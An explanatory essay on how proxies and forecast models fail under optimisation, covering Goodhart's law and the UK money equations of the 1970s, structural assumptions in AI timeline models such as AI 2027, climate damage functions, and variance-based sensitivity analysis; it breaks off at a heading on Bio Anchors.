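# Proxy measures and forecasts under optimisation: why improving the inputs can leave the real quantity behind

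## What proxies and forecasts are, and what Goodhart observed

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a real quantity, meaning something that people care about but cannot easily measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, doctors use cholesterol as a proxy for the risk of a heart attack, and central banks have used the amount of money in the economy as a proxy for future inflation. People adopt a proxy because it has moved with the real quantity in the past, and usually also because it is cheaper to measure or available sooner.

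A forecast model puts one or more such measurements to work. It is a rule, in mathematical terms a function, that turns inputs into an estimate of the real quantity:

estimate of Y = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here Y is the real quantity, the x's are the inputs (values that someone has measured or assumed), and f is the model's structure (the equations and links that lead from the inputs to the estimate). A weather forecast, a credit score and a projected date for a new technology all have this form. An estimate can be wrong because of an input or because of the structure, and more careful measurement corrects only the inputs.

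### Reading, selecting and acting

A bank might use a model to estimate the chance that a borrower will repay. The inputs are the borrower's late payments over two years, the share of the credit limit in use, and the age of their oldest account.

The bank can read the forecast by running the model on its existing loans, then set money aside for the expected losses. It can also use the forecast to select, by ranking new applicants and lending only to the top 5%, which doesn't change the applicants themselves. A third possibility is that someone changes the inputs. For example, an applicant who wants a better score might persuade an uncle to add him to a thirty-year-old account, which raises the age of his oldest account from two years to thirty. Statisticians call this an intervention, which means setting an input to a new value rather than observing the value it already has.

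The model's past accuracy is evidence about how well it works when we only read its estimates, and about little else. Suppose the estimates were right on average over 100,000 past loans, to borrowers who had come by their late payments and old accounts in the ordinary way. That record carries over to new borrowers as long as they are the same sort of people in the same circumstances. The estimates may still be wrong on average among the top 5% of scores, because a high score comes partly from real reliability and partly from error in the borrower's favour, and choosing the highest scores selects for both. An analyst can check for this by comparing estimates with outcomes at each level of the score, but the overall average will not reveal it. The record is no use for the applicant whose uncle helped him acquire a thirty-year-old account in an afternoon. Among past borrowers, an account that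 old went with thirty years of paying bills, and hardly anyone had acquired one so quickly. His score goes up, but his chance of repaying does not change.

People put optimisation pressure on a proxy when they select by it, act on it or reward others for it. Lending to the better-scoring half of applicants puts less pressure on a credit score than lending only to the best one in a thousand. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases in which such optimisation makes the statistical link between goal and proxy collapse. The term is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who encountered the problem in his own equations.

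### The British money equations

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968 as a monetary economist on loan from the London School of Economics. The Bank asked him to find out whether the public's demand for money was predictable. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart describes this as perhaps the crucial point of dispute between the Monetarists, who followed Milton Friedman, and the Keynesian economists then dominant at the Bank. His results, published in 1970, suggested a quite stable relationship for both narrow money (M1, which is cash and current accounts) and broad money (M3, which also includes deposits that pay interest).

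The equations rested on a simple account of behaviour. The amount of money people want to hold, M*, depends on real income Y, the price level P and the interest rate r on competing assets. Each quarter people close a fixed share of the gap between what they hold and what they want to hold:

log M*ₜ = a₀ + a₁ log Yₜ + a₂ log Pₜ + a₃ log(1 + rₜ)

log Mₜ − log Mₜ₋₁ = (1 − γ)(log M*ₜ − log Mₜ₋₁)

The Bank later re-estimated the M3 equation on data from late 1963 to the autumn of 1971 and estimated γ at 0.641, so holders closed about 36% of the gap each quarter. A 1% rise in real income raised their holdings by 0.16% at once and by 0.45% in the long run. The equation's standard error, which is roughly how far it typically missed, was just under 1%.

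The Bank, which until then had only read the equations, now used them as one argument for changing policy. The main British banks had been under direct credit controls almost continuously since 1939, and the Bank thought these controls were inefficient and increasingly easy to get round. If the demand for money was stable, and fell when interest rates rose, the authorities could control the money supply through interest rates and drop the direct controls. The Treasury feared an explosion of credit but gave way, and the new policy, called Competition and Credit Control, began in September 1971. In March 1972 another Bank paper still described such equations as accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy".

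Two and a half years later the Bank published a post-mortem, Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, which ran the equations fitted to the old period forward over the ten quarters from the end of 1971 to the beginning of 1974. The test was lenient, because Hacche used the actual figures for income, prices and interest rates, and even the previous quarter's actual money stock, so errors in those inputs could not explain a miss. If the old relationships had held, about 95% of the outcomes should have fallen within two standard errors of the forecast. The M3 forecast was too low in nine of the ten quarters, and by more than two standard errors in eight of them. The forecast for companies' holdings of broad money missed by more than 11% in the third quarter of 1973, which was over five standard errors. Over the whole period, M3 grew by about 75% and M1 by about 20%.

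The M1 equation did much better, with only two large misses, and the contrast is a clue to what had happened. Before 1971 the big high-street banks had agreed to pay depositors a standard 2% below the Bank of England's own rate. The reform ended that agreement, and banks began to compete for large deposits and to issue certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts that pay a market rate of interest. The value of certificates held by companies and the public rose from about £420 million in September 1971 to £1,470 million at the end of 1972. At times a large company could borrow from one bank and redeposit the money at a profit, which increased M3 without anybody spending more. The equations had no term for interest on deposits because it had shown no detectable influence in the old data, but after 1971 it mattered a good deal. The policy had changed the relationships that the Bank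 relied on when designing it.

Critics of this explanation held that monetary policy had simply been too lax and had left the public with more money than it wanted. Hacche replied that a general excess of money should have appeared in M1 too, and in households' holdings during 1972, but it had not. That seems a good answer but an incomplete one, because adding the new deposit rate to the equations explained only part of the error. Goodhart also conceded that, with hindsight, policy in those years was far too weak. In his slides *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s* (2011), the historian Duncan Needham attributes part of the monetary explosion of 1972–73, and of the banking crisis that followed, to the failed equations.

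The episode was less tidy than popular versions of it, in which a sound relationship broke down on the day that policy touched it. In *A transactions demand for money* (1978), Coghlan re-examined the M1 equations with several more years of data and concluded that they had never been strictly stable. The 1960s had been too uneventful to reveal their faults. With a more flexible treatment of time lags, Coghlan found a stable relationship for M1 that held both before and after the reform. The case for a real breakdown rests on broad money, where Coghlan also thought that the traditional relationship had broken down.

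### Three versions of the law

In 1975 the Reserve Bank of Australia invited Goodhart to a conference in Sydney. In his paper, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), he called the British experience since 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy". Other countries had had similar trouble by then, and Goodhart noticed that the equations that failed worst were nearly always those for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen to watch. This led to the remark that made him famous, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

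Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation, unlike the Lucas critique, a more developed argument about how people respond to a change of policy. The oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed any equation. Central banks had also tended to pick the measure of money with the steadiest record, and a measure picked for its past record is likely to do less well afterwards even if nobody tries to control it. That would bring the chosen measure back to the level of the others, but it would not make it the worst of them, as Goodhart reported it was.

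The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'*. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it reveals about any particular student. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related observation in the 1970s, probably before Goodhart. He wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

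These are different claims. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two variables, applies when someone uses that relationship for control, and includes the hedge "tend to", which he left out when he quoted himself in 1997. Strathern's is about the measure alone and has no hedge. It doesn't quite fit Britain in 1972, when M3 was still a good count of the money in bank accounts but had lost its link with incomes and interest rates. Campbell's is a matter of degree. It is the only one of the three to name a mechanism, corruption, and it goes further than the others by predicting harm to the activity itself. On Campbell's view, when a school teaches to the test, its scores become a worse measure of what pupils know, and the pupils also learn less.

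The popular wording has misled people about Goodhart's opinion. He worked for a central bank, and the essay *Goodhart as epistemologist* points out that someone in that job could hardly have thought targets were a bad idea in general. He was warning about what an estimated equation can support.

### Four mechanisms under one name

None of the three statements explains how a proxy fails, and it can fail in several ways. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on AI alignment, proposed a division into four in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, with basketball as the running example:

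- Regressional: choosing the cases with the highest proxy also chooses the cases in which error happens to flatter, so a random seven-footer will probably be a worse player than the best man of six foot three.
- Causal: the proxy and the real quantity move together without the proxy producing the real quantity, so nobody grows taller by taking up basketball.
- Extremal: very high values of the proxy occur in circumstances unlike those in which people observed the link, as with Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, who needed leg braces to walk.
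- Adversarial: other people with aims of their own learn which proxy counts and make it look good, as when hopeful players lie about their height.

A reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the regressional kind is not what Goodhart meant. If taller players are better on average all the way up the scale, height is as good a guide among the very tall as it was before, though always an imperfect one. The reply also finds "adversarial" too broad, because the label covers executives who inflate reported earnings to collect a bonus but could equally cover a tax threshold that makes it costly to earn slightly more, where nobody deceives anybody.

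The objection is right about the history, and Manheim and Garrabrant grant that their categories do not match the original discussion. In answering the reply, Manheim also agreed that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work. The British case supports the objection. *Goodhart Taxonomy* names the adversarial mechanism as the main one behind the original law, but the banks of 1972 wanted market share and had no interest in the level of M3, which grew as a by-product of rules that the authorities themselves had rewritten.

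The division is still useful because each mechanism calls for a different response. If the only problem is regressional, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet, but the chooser should expect less from it than the proxy suggests. In the extremal case, that option may be the worst available. The causal problem affects people who intervene without knowing what produces the real quantity, but not those who only select among options. Keeping the proxy secret can help against adversaries, but it doesn't help with the other three problems.

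All four can affect a person who knows that the proxy is only a proxy. Surrogation is forgetting this and treating the measure as the thing itself. For example, a manager whose job is to raise customer satisfaction comes to believe that the survey score *is* customer satisfaction. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler, the accounting researchers who coined the term, found that pay tied to a measure makes surrogation worse, and that it persists after the incentive is gone.

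## How a summary figure hides the assumption that produces it

Most readers of a forecast see a single figure, such as a median date or a cost per tonne of carbon. Those who doubt it usually question the inputs, because a report lists them in a table and anyone can have an opinion about them. The equations are harder to examine, but they may matter more.

Suppose a town of 10,000 people grew by 1,000 last year. If it keeps adding 1,000 people a year, it will have 30,000 in twenty years. If it keeps growing by 10% a year, it will have about 67,000. A better count of last year's growth would not help us choose between these forecasts. If the true increase was between 900 and 1,100, the first forecast ranges from 28,000 to 32,000 and the second from 56,000 to 81,000.

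Doubt about the count is input uncertainty, while doubt about whether growth adds or multiplies is structural uncertainty. Forecasters often handle input uncertainty by running a model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, then reporting the spread of results. That spread leaves out structural uncertainty unless the runs also use different equations, though it can look like a full account of what the forecaster doesn't know.

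### A curve that reaches infinity on schedule

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. In a technical appendix, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of their two models gave a median date of August 2027 with Lifland's inputs.

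That model extended a trend in "time horizons", which the research organisation METR measures. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and ran until the horizon reached the threshold for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic put that threshold at a month and a half of human work, and Lifland put it at ten years.

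In somewhat under half of the simulated runs, the doubling time stayed constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. In a similar share, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The write-up described this second curve in words and gave no equation. In June 2025 the blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, supplied one. If the first doubling takes T₀, the next takes 0.9T₀, the next 0.81T₀, and so on. These times form a geometric series, and although it has infinitely many terms, its sum is finite:

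T₀ + 0.9T₀ + 0.81T₀ + … = T₀ / (1 − 0.9) = T₀ / 0.1

With T₀ at 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The time horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start. At 45 months the bracket reaches zero and H becomes infinite. For any later date the bracket is negative, and the equation returns a number that is partly imaginary.

H₀ does not appear in the bracket, so AI's starting ability has no effect on when the curve reaches infinity and only a modest effect on when it crosses a threshold shortly before that. At 2,000 working hours a year, a 15-minute horizon must double about 10 times to reach Jurkovic's threshold. This takes 29 months because each doubling is faster than the last. Lifland's threshold is eighty times higher, yet the curve reaches it less than eight months later. With a constant doubling time, the two dates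 would be more than two years apart.

A Reddit user, mambo-12345, changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is too short for an AI to do anything at all. The most likely date for a superhuman coder stayed in the middle of 2026. The median moved only to 2035, presumably because the runs with other curves had to go through all 36 or so extra doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, those doublings would add more than thirteen years, but on the shrinking schedule they delay Jurkovic's threshold by about 15 months.

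The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) accepts the algebra but rejects the test. It argues that how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, shifting the whole curve to the right so that the doubling time is back at 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. With this correction, working back 36 doublings from 15 minutes, each one longer than the next, gives a first doubling of about 16 years, and the horizon becomes infinite after about 163 years.

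This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, which changed one input and held fixed another that should have moved with it. But it also shows how much the forecast depends on the two remaining numbers, the latest doubling time and the 10%. The forecasters sampled the doubling time from a wide range, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. They held the 10% fixed in every run and did not explain why they chose it. At 5%, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months, and at 15% after 30. At 0% it would never reach infinity because it would be an ordinary exponential, so the 10%, which looks like one more input, also determines what kind of curve the model uses.

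### Why the curve might still bend upwards

Lifland's main argument for the accelerating curve relies on METR's definition of a task's length as the time people take to complete it. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with finite computation, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. He adds that very long tasks draw on a common set of skills, such as planning, splitting up the work and noticing mistakes. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks should therefore take less new ability than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

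The first argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins. The AI Futures Project grants that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, though its forecasters think this less likely. To estimate the timing, Lifland judged how hard different doublings would be before checking what his answers implied for the model. When he compared tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, his answers implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, but the figure rose to about 30% when he compared weeks with years. He says these are one programmer's intuitions, and they point to a curve that is shaped differently from the model's, gentler at first and much steeper later. He found no better curve that was equally simple, so he kept the old one and changed the 10% reduction to a median of 8%.

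The equation also implies that, near the end of the curve, AI would take about five weeks to go from doing tasks that take a person 1,000 years to doing tasks that take 10,000. This is hard to believe, because five weeks leaves little time to gather new data, build new computers or train a new system. AI's help with research doesn't explain the speed, since the model accounts for that separately.

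Past data cannot show which curve is right. titotal fitted two curves to the 11 available data points. Both had three adjustable parameters and grew faster than exponentially, and their fits were almost indistinguishable. Yet one reached infinity before 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months in 2030. Six more curves, each based on a plausible account of which points to trust, put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never. The forecasters liked this analysis and wrote that it would have suited their own blog.

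Lifland and Jurkovic's second and preferred model began with scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores to estimate when AI would reach 1.5, their figure for the best human. An S-shaped curve needs a ceiling, and they assumed 2.0. They also tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the choice made little difference. But all of these values are above 1.5, and titotal pointed out that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. A range of inputs can look wide and still leave the important assumption untested. The fitted curve did not feed into the simulation, because the forecasters entered their own dates by hand. They replied that the fit had informed those dates, and they have since made this clearer in the write-up.

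### A bug worth nine months

The most serious outright mistake was also in the structure. Both models assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. In Lifland's version, research ran at 1.1 times the normal pace at the start and 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrived. The code filled in the values between them by multiplying by a constant factor at each step, which made the halfway value 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5. Lifland had meant to do this only to the part above 1, which is the extra speed that AI contributes. That part rises from 0.1 to 7.5 and has a geometric mean of 0.87, so the halfway value should have been 1.87.

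Neither end point was wrong, so checking them would not have revealed the error. The critic titotal found it by running the model backwards. The model implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times the normal pace, which makes no sense if the normal pace means research without help from AI. Fixing the error made the median nine months later. Together with other corrections, some of them from another critic, Peter Johnson, the fix moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid each critic $500.

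In principle, titotal wants a model to have strong theory behind it or a good match with past data before anyone bases decisions on it, and recommends plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters answer that people have to decide anyway. They argue that someone choosing whether to start law school implicitly assumes a date for advanced AI, even if they refuse to name one, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That is reasonable for someone who knows how the model works, but less helpful to the much larger number of people who saw only the forecast year.

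### What happened to the date

A flaw in a model's structure removes one reason to believe its forecast, but the forecast date may still be right for other reasons. The project's later forecasts illustrate this, because they moved in both directions.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would help less before that point. By April 2026 the forecast dates were moving earlier again. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

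By August the group also wanted forecasts that did not depend on the disputed curve. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called it a huge weakness of the time-horizon method that disagreement about faster-than-exponential growth could produce "vastly different predictions". They added two other methods, one based on company revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. The simplest uplift model assumes that the extra speed, meaning the uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. The present level of AI does affect this forecast, since a present uplift of only 1.25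 would make the date ten months later.

The three routes gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the group found mildly encouraging. Agreement between different equations is better evidence than a narrow spread from one equation. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it could be, because the same people supplied the inputs to all three. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a note that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

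In November 2026, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a figure was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company would prefer such systems to a team of the world's best human researchers, which makes this a more demanding milestone than the automated coder. Several simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

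The faulty equation would therefore have given a critic in 2025 far too little reason to conclude that AI would not transform research in 2027. The November update does not vindicate the equation either. The new forecast rests mainly on a measurement that nobody had in April 2025, and that measurement differed from what the group's own much-improved model had predicted. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion.

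### When harder tasks bring investment sooner

Readers can work out the 45-month limit from one sentence of the AI 2027 write-up. An assumption is harder to find in a model published in 2023 by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The model estimates how AI will spread through mental work, and its headline results were that AI would be able to do 20% of such work by about 2036 and all of it by about 2040. Davidson called the interval between these points "takeoff".

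In the model, AI can take over a given share of tasks once developers train a system with enough computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and adjusted for improvements in software. Users choose two numbers. The first, "top", is the computation needed to automate everything. Davidson set it at 10³⁶ FLOP, in line with Bio Anchors, an earlier report that estimated it from comparisons with the brain. The second, "gap", is how many times more computation full automation needs than 20% automation, and he set it at 10⁴. The code works out all the other requirements from these two. It takes the seventh root of the gap, calls it "unit", and sets

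20% automation = top / unit⁷

10% automation = top / unit^8.5

5% automation = top / unit^9.5

Since unit⁷ is the gap, the first line only restates the definition. The assumption enters in the third line. Dividing that line by the first shows that the requirement for 5% automation is the 20% requirement divided by unit^2.5. A larger gap means a larger unit, so for a fixed 20% requirement, harder last tasks imply easier first ones.

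Suppose a user learns something that makes the hardest jobs look a thousand times harder to automate, perhaps because they need a more demanding kind of training. The easier jobs look no harder than before, so the user raises top from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ and the gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷, which keeps the 20% requirement at 10³². The unit rises from about 3.7 to 10.

| Share of tasks automated | FLOP needed before | FLOP needed after | Change |
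|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ | 1,000 times more |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² | none |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3.2 × 10³⁰ | about 4 times less |
| 5% | 3.7 × 10³⁰ | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | about 12 times less |

The fall in the early requirements affects the rest of the simulation because investors "wake up" to AI's value and invest heavily once it has automated 6% of tasks. The 6% requirement lies between those for 5% and 10%, and it falls about tenfold. Bad news about the hardest tasks thus brings the investment forward by about two and a half years.

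The model gives an equally odd result in the opposite case. If some trick will make full automation possible as soon as AI reaches 20% automation, the gap shrinks to almost nothing. That is good news for AI developers, but investors in the model wake up to AI three years later, because the early tasks there have become as hard as the late ones.

The assumption has some merit, because if tasks are bunched together in difficulty above the 20% mark, they may well be bunched together below it too, as Davidson himself has pointed out. But he also wrote that he expected the distance from about 1% to 20% automation to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. With his own best guesses, the code allows at most a factor of 100 for the first distance and 10,000 for the second. He seems to have chosen the formulas partly for convenience, and others are easy to write. If the code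 instead sets the early requirements as fixed fractions of the 20% requirement, the thousandfold update leaves the early milestones where they were, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of about 8.6. This alternative is also flawed, because news about late tasks then has no effect on early ones.

You can't see the model's strange response to changed inputs from the headline date, 2040, because that date is the output for only one set of inputs. Even someone who experimented might have missed it, because raising top on its own makes every requirement rise in proportion, which looks sensible. The oddity appears only when the user changes both numbers together and then looks at an intermediate result, the date of the investment boom. The final date combines two opposite effects, since full automation needs more computation but the money to pay for it comes earlier.

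Inputs also mattered in this model. The AI Futures Project reports that some of Davidson's key estimates seem to have been far off, and that correcting them moves his median from about 2040 to about 2030. Those errors moved the date more than many quirks in the model's structure would, but readers were already looking for errors of that kind.

The formulas also affect what people take to be general lessons. One of Davidson's takeaways was that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation arrives earlier. This follows almost by definition in the model. With that difficulty held fixed, a slower takeoff means a larger gap, which makes the early tasks easier and brings in money sooner. In reality, whatever slows takeoff may also slow everything else. If companies struggle to fit AI into their work, for example, human researchers may also be harder to replace.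 A user can represent this by raising the gap to 10⁷, making AI a poorer substitute for human researchers, and removing the model's option of trading training computation against runtime computation. The model then gives a slower takeoff and a later date. The takeaway is true only if the causes of a slow takeoff are largely separate from the causes of a late one, and Davidson did not argue that they are.

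### The price of a tonne of carbon

Economists had a similar argument a decade earlier about the social cost of carbon, a figure that governments use when writing regulations. It is the damage, in today's money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To calculate it, climate-economy models estimate the warming that emissions cause, use a "damage function" to convert that warming into lost output, and use a discount rate to convert future losses into a present value.

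Robert Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, argued that these models were close to useless for setting policy, because the modeller's choices at the last two stages largely determined the answer. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts for 76 cents today. At 3% it counts for $5.20, and at 1.5% for about $22.60. Economists disagree about the right rate partly because they disagree about how much weight to give people not yet born. In 2010 a US government working group put the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $5 with a rate of 5%, $21 with 3% and $35 with 2.5%, and officials and newspapers mostly quoted the $21 figure.

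Pindyck called the damage functions "completely ad hoc". A common form, close to the one in William Nordhaus's model DICE, makes the damage grow with the square of the warming, T, in degrees Celsius:

share of output lost = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)²)

Martin Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, added the term (T/6.081)^6.754 inside the outer bracket. At 2°C both versions give a loss of about 1% of output, so it would be hard to tell from experience of mild warming which is right. At 6°C the original version gives a loss of 8% and Weitzman's gives 50%. He chose his numbers to produce that 50%, as an alternative to a figure he found implausibly low.

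Some modellers suggested treating the unknown numbers as random and running the models many times. Pindyck (2017), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, replied that this would gain nothing when nobody knows the right relationships. He is right that random draws cannot correct a wrong equation, but they do show how widely the results could vary if the equation holds.

A better reply was to replace the invented functions with measured ones. Frances Moore and colleagues (2017), in *New Science of Climate Change Impacts on Agriculture Implies Higher Social Cost of Carbon*, rebuilt the farming component of a standard model from recent research on crop yields. Farming went from gaining $2.70 for each extra tonne of carbon dioxide to losing $8.50, and the total social cost more than doubled. Kevin Rennert, Frank Errickson, Brian Prest and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive Evidence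 Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO₂*, built a new model with separate damage estimates for farming, energy use, rising seas, and deaths from heat and cold. Their central figure was $185 a tonne, when the US government was using $51.

This work weakens Pindyck's complaint about damage functions, though the complaint still applies to catastrophes, for which there is little to measure. His complaint about discounting still mostly applies. The government's estimate of $51 was based on a 3% discount rate, at which the new model gives $80. Lowering the rate to 2% accounts for the rest of the rise to $185. Rennert and colleagues had evidence for the lower rate, since real interest rates had fallen for decades. But interest rates reflect how people now trade their own money over time, which doesn't determine how much a death in 2120 should count.

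## How to find which inputs drive a result

A forecast model may have dozens of inputs, too many to research them all. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes when the inputs change, so that people can focus their research where it will make the most difference. It normally follows an uncertainty analysis, in which the forecaster varies the inputs to see how widely the results spread. The sensitivity analysis then works out how much of that spread comes from each input.

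### Changing one input at a time

In the simplest method, an analyst first runs the model with the best estimate of every input. She then runs it with one input at the top of its plausible range and again with that input at the bottom, returns the input to its best estimate, and repeats this for each of the other inputs. Ten inputs need only 21 runs, and the results are easy to explain because only one input changes at a time.

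Changing one input at a time works if each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others, but it can fail badly when inputs interact. Suppose a trader's profit tomorrow is the number of shares he holds multiplied by the change in their price. The number of shares can be negative, because traders can sell borrowed shares and gain when the price falls. An analyst knows nothing about his position or the market, so her best estimate of both inputs is zero. If she sets the price change to £5 and leaves the shareholding at zero, the profit is zero. It is also zero if she sets the shareholding to 1,000 and leaves the price change at zero. She would conclude that neither input matters, although holding 1,000 shares through a £5 fall loses £5,000.

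Andrea Saltelli, a statistician and long-standing critic of changing one input at a time, gives a chemical example in UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016). A reaction may become explosive only at a particular combination of conditions, which an analyst using this method will never try. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), by Saltelli and Paola Annoni, makes the same point with geometry. If each input's range is one side of a box, the analyst starts at the centre and never leaves the largest ball that fits inside. With three inputs the ball fills about half of the box, but with ten it fills only 0.25%, so more than 99.75% goes unexplored. That percentage is a little misleading as a criticism of the method, since any finite number of runs leaves nearly all of the box empty. The corners are a better argument, because a ten-input box has 1,024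 of them, each with every input at an extreme, and the analyst never goes near one.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 280 highly cited papers. In 57 of them, or 20%, the researchers used a flawed method, changing one input at a time in a clearly non-linear model. Another 125 papers were too unclear to judge. The flawed share rises to 37% if the unclear papers are left out, and to 65% if they are counted as flawed. An article Saltelli published the year before put the figure at 96%, but that came from a keyword search, which misses papers that use a sound method without naming it. The 20% seems the safest figure, because a badly described method may still be sound.

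Modellers have understandable reasons for the habit. They trust their central estimates, and a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change together, though changing them together is also a good way to find bugs. A less innocent reason is that a proper analysis may give an embarrassingly wide range of results. A client who has paid for a cost-benefit study doesn't want to hear that the project might bring a large gain or a large loss.

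### Dividing up the variance

The standard alternative varies all the inputs together and works with the variance of the output, V(Y), which is the average squared distance from the mean. Its two main measures are Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index of an input Xⱼ is

Sⱼ = V( E(Y | Xⱼ) ) / V(Y)

To calculate Sⱼ, the analyst fixes Xⱼ at some value and averages the output over all the other inputs. She repeats this for other values of Xⱼ, then divides the variance of those averages by the output's total variance. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues, 2022) describes Sⱼ as the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we could fix Xⱼ.

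The total-effect index also includes interactions:

Tⱼ = E( V(Y | X₋ⱼ) ) / V(Y)

Here X₋ⱼ stands for every input except Xⱼ, so Tⱼ is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew all the others exactly. With three independent inputs,

T₁ = S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃

where S₁₂ is the part of the variance that comes from the interaction of the first two inputs, and so on. If S and T are equal for every input, there are no interactions. In the trader's case, S is 0 for both inputs and T is 1 for both. Learning his shareholding alone does not reduce the uncertainty about his profit on average, but learning the price change as well removes all of it.

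A computer can estimate T by drawing a random set of inputs, running the model, then redrawing only Xⱼ and running it again. Half the squared change in the output, averaged over many such pairs, estimates the numerator of the formula. Doing this for all k inputs with N draws takes N(k + 1) runs. A thousand draws for ten inputs means 11,000 runs, which is easy for a spreadsheet but may be too many for a large climate model.

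Many forecasts multiply their inputs, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which removes the interactions. Suppose a health service estimates the yearly cost of a drug as patients × doses per patient × price per dose. In base-10 logarithms, the standard deviations (typical errors) are 0.1 for patients, 0.1 for doses and 0.3 for the price. An error of 0.1 means being wrong by a factor of about 1.26, and 0.3 means a factor of about 2. If the errors are independent, their variances add:

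0.1² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.11

Patients and doses therefore each contribute 9% of the variance, and the price contributes 82%. The price is three times as uncertain as either of the others but contributes nine times as much variance, because variance is based on squared errors. The estimate of total cost is typically off by a factor of 2.15. Counting the patients exactly would reduce that only to 2.07, while finding out the price would reduce it to 1.38.

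These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. If the service had been overconfident about the price and given it a standard deviation of 0.1, each input would appear to contribute a third. An input the modeller holds fixed gets an index of zero, however wrong its value is. The disputed 10% reduction in the AI 2027 model would have scored zero, because it was the same in every run.

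An index also leaves out the effect of the choice of equation, unless the analyst varies the equation too. In the forecasts for the growing town, last year's growth has an index of 100% under either equation, although the choice of equation more than doubled the forecast. The analyst can see this effect only by running each equation separately and comparing the results.

### What went wrong with Bio Anchors

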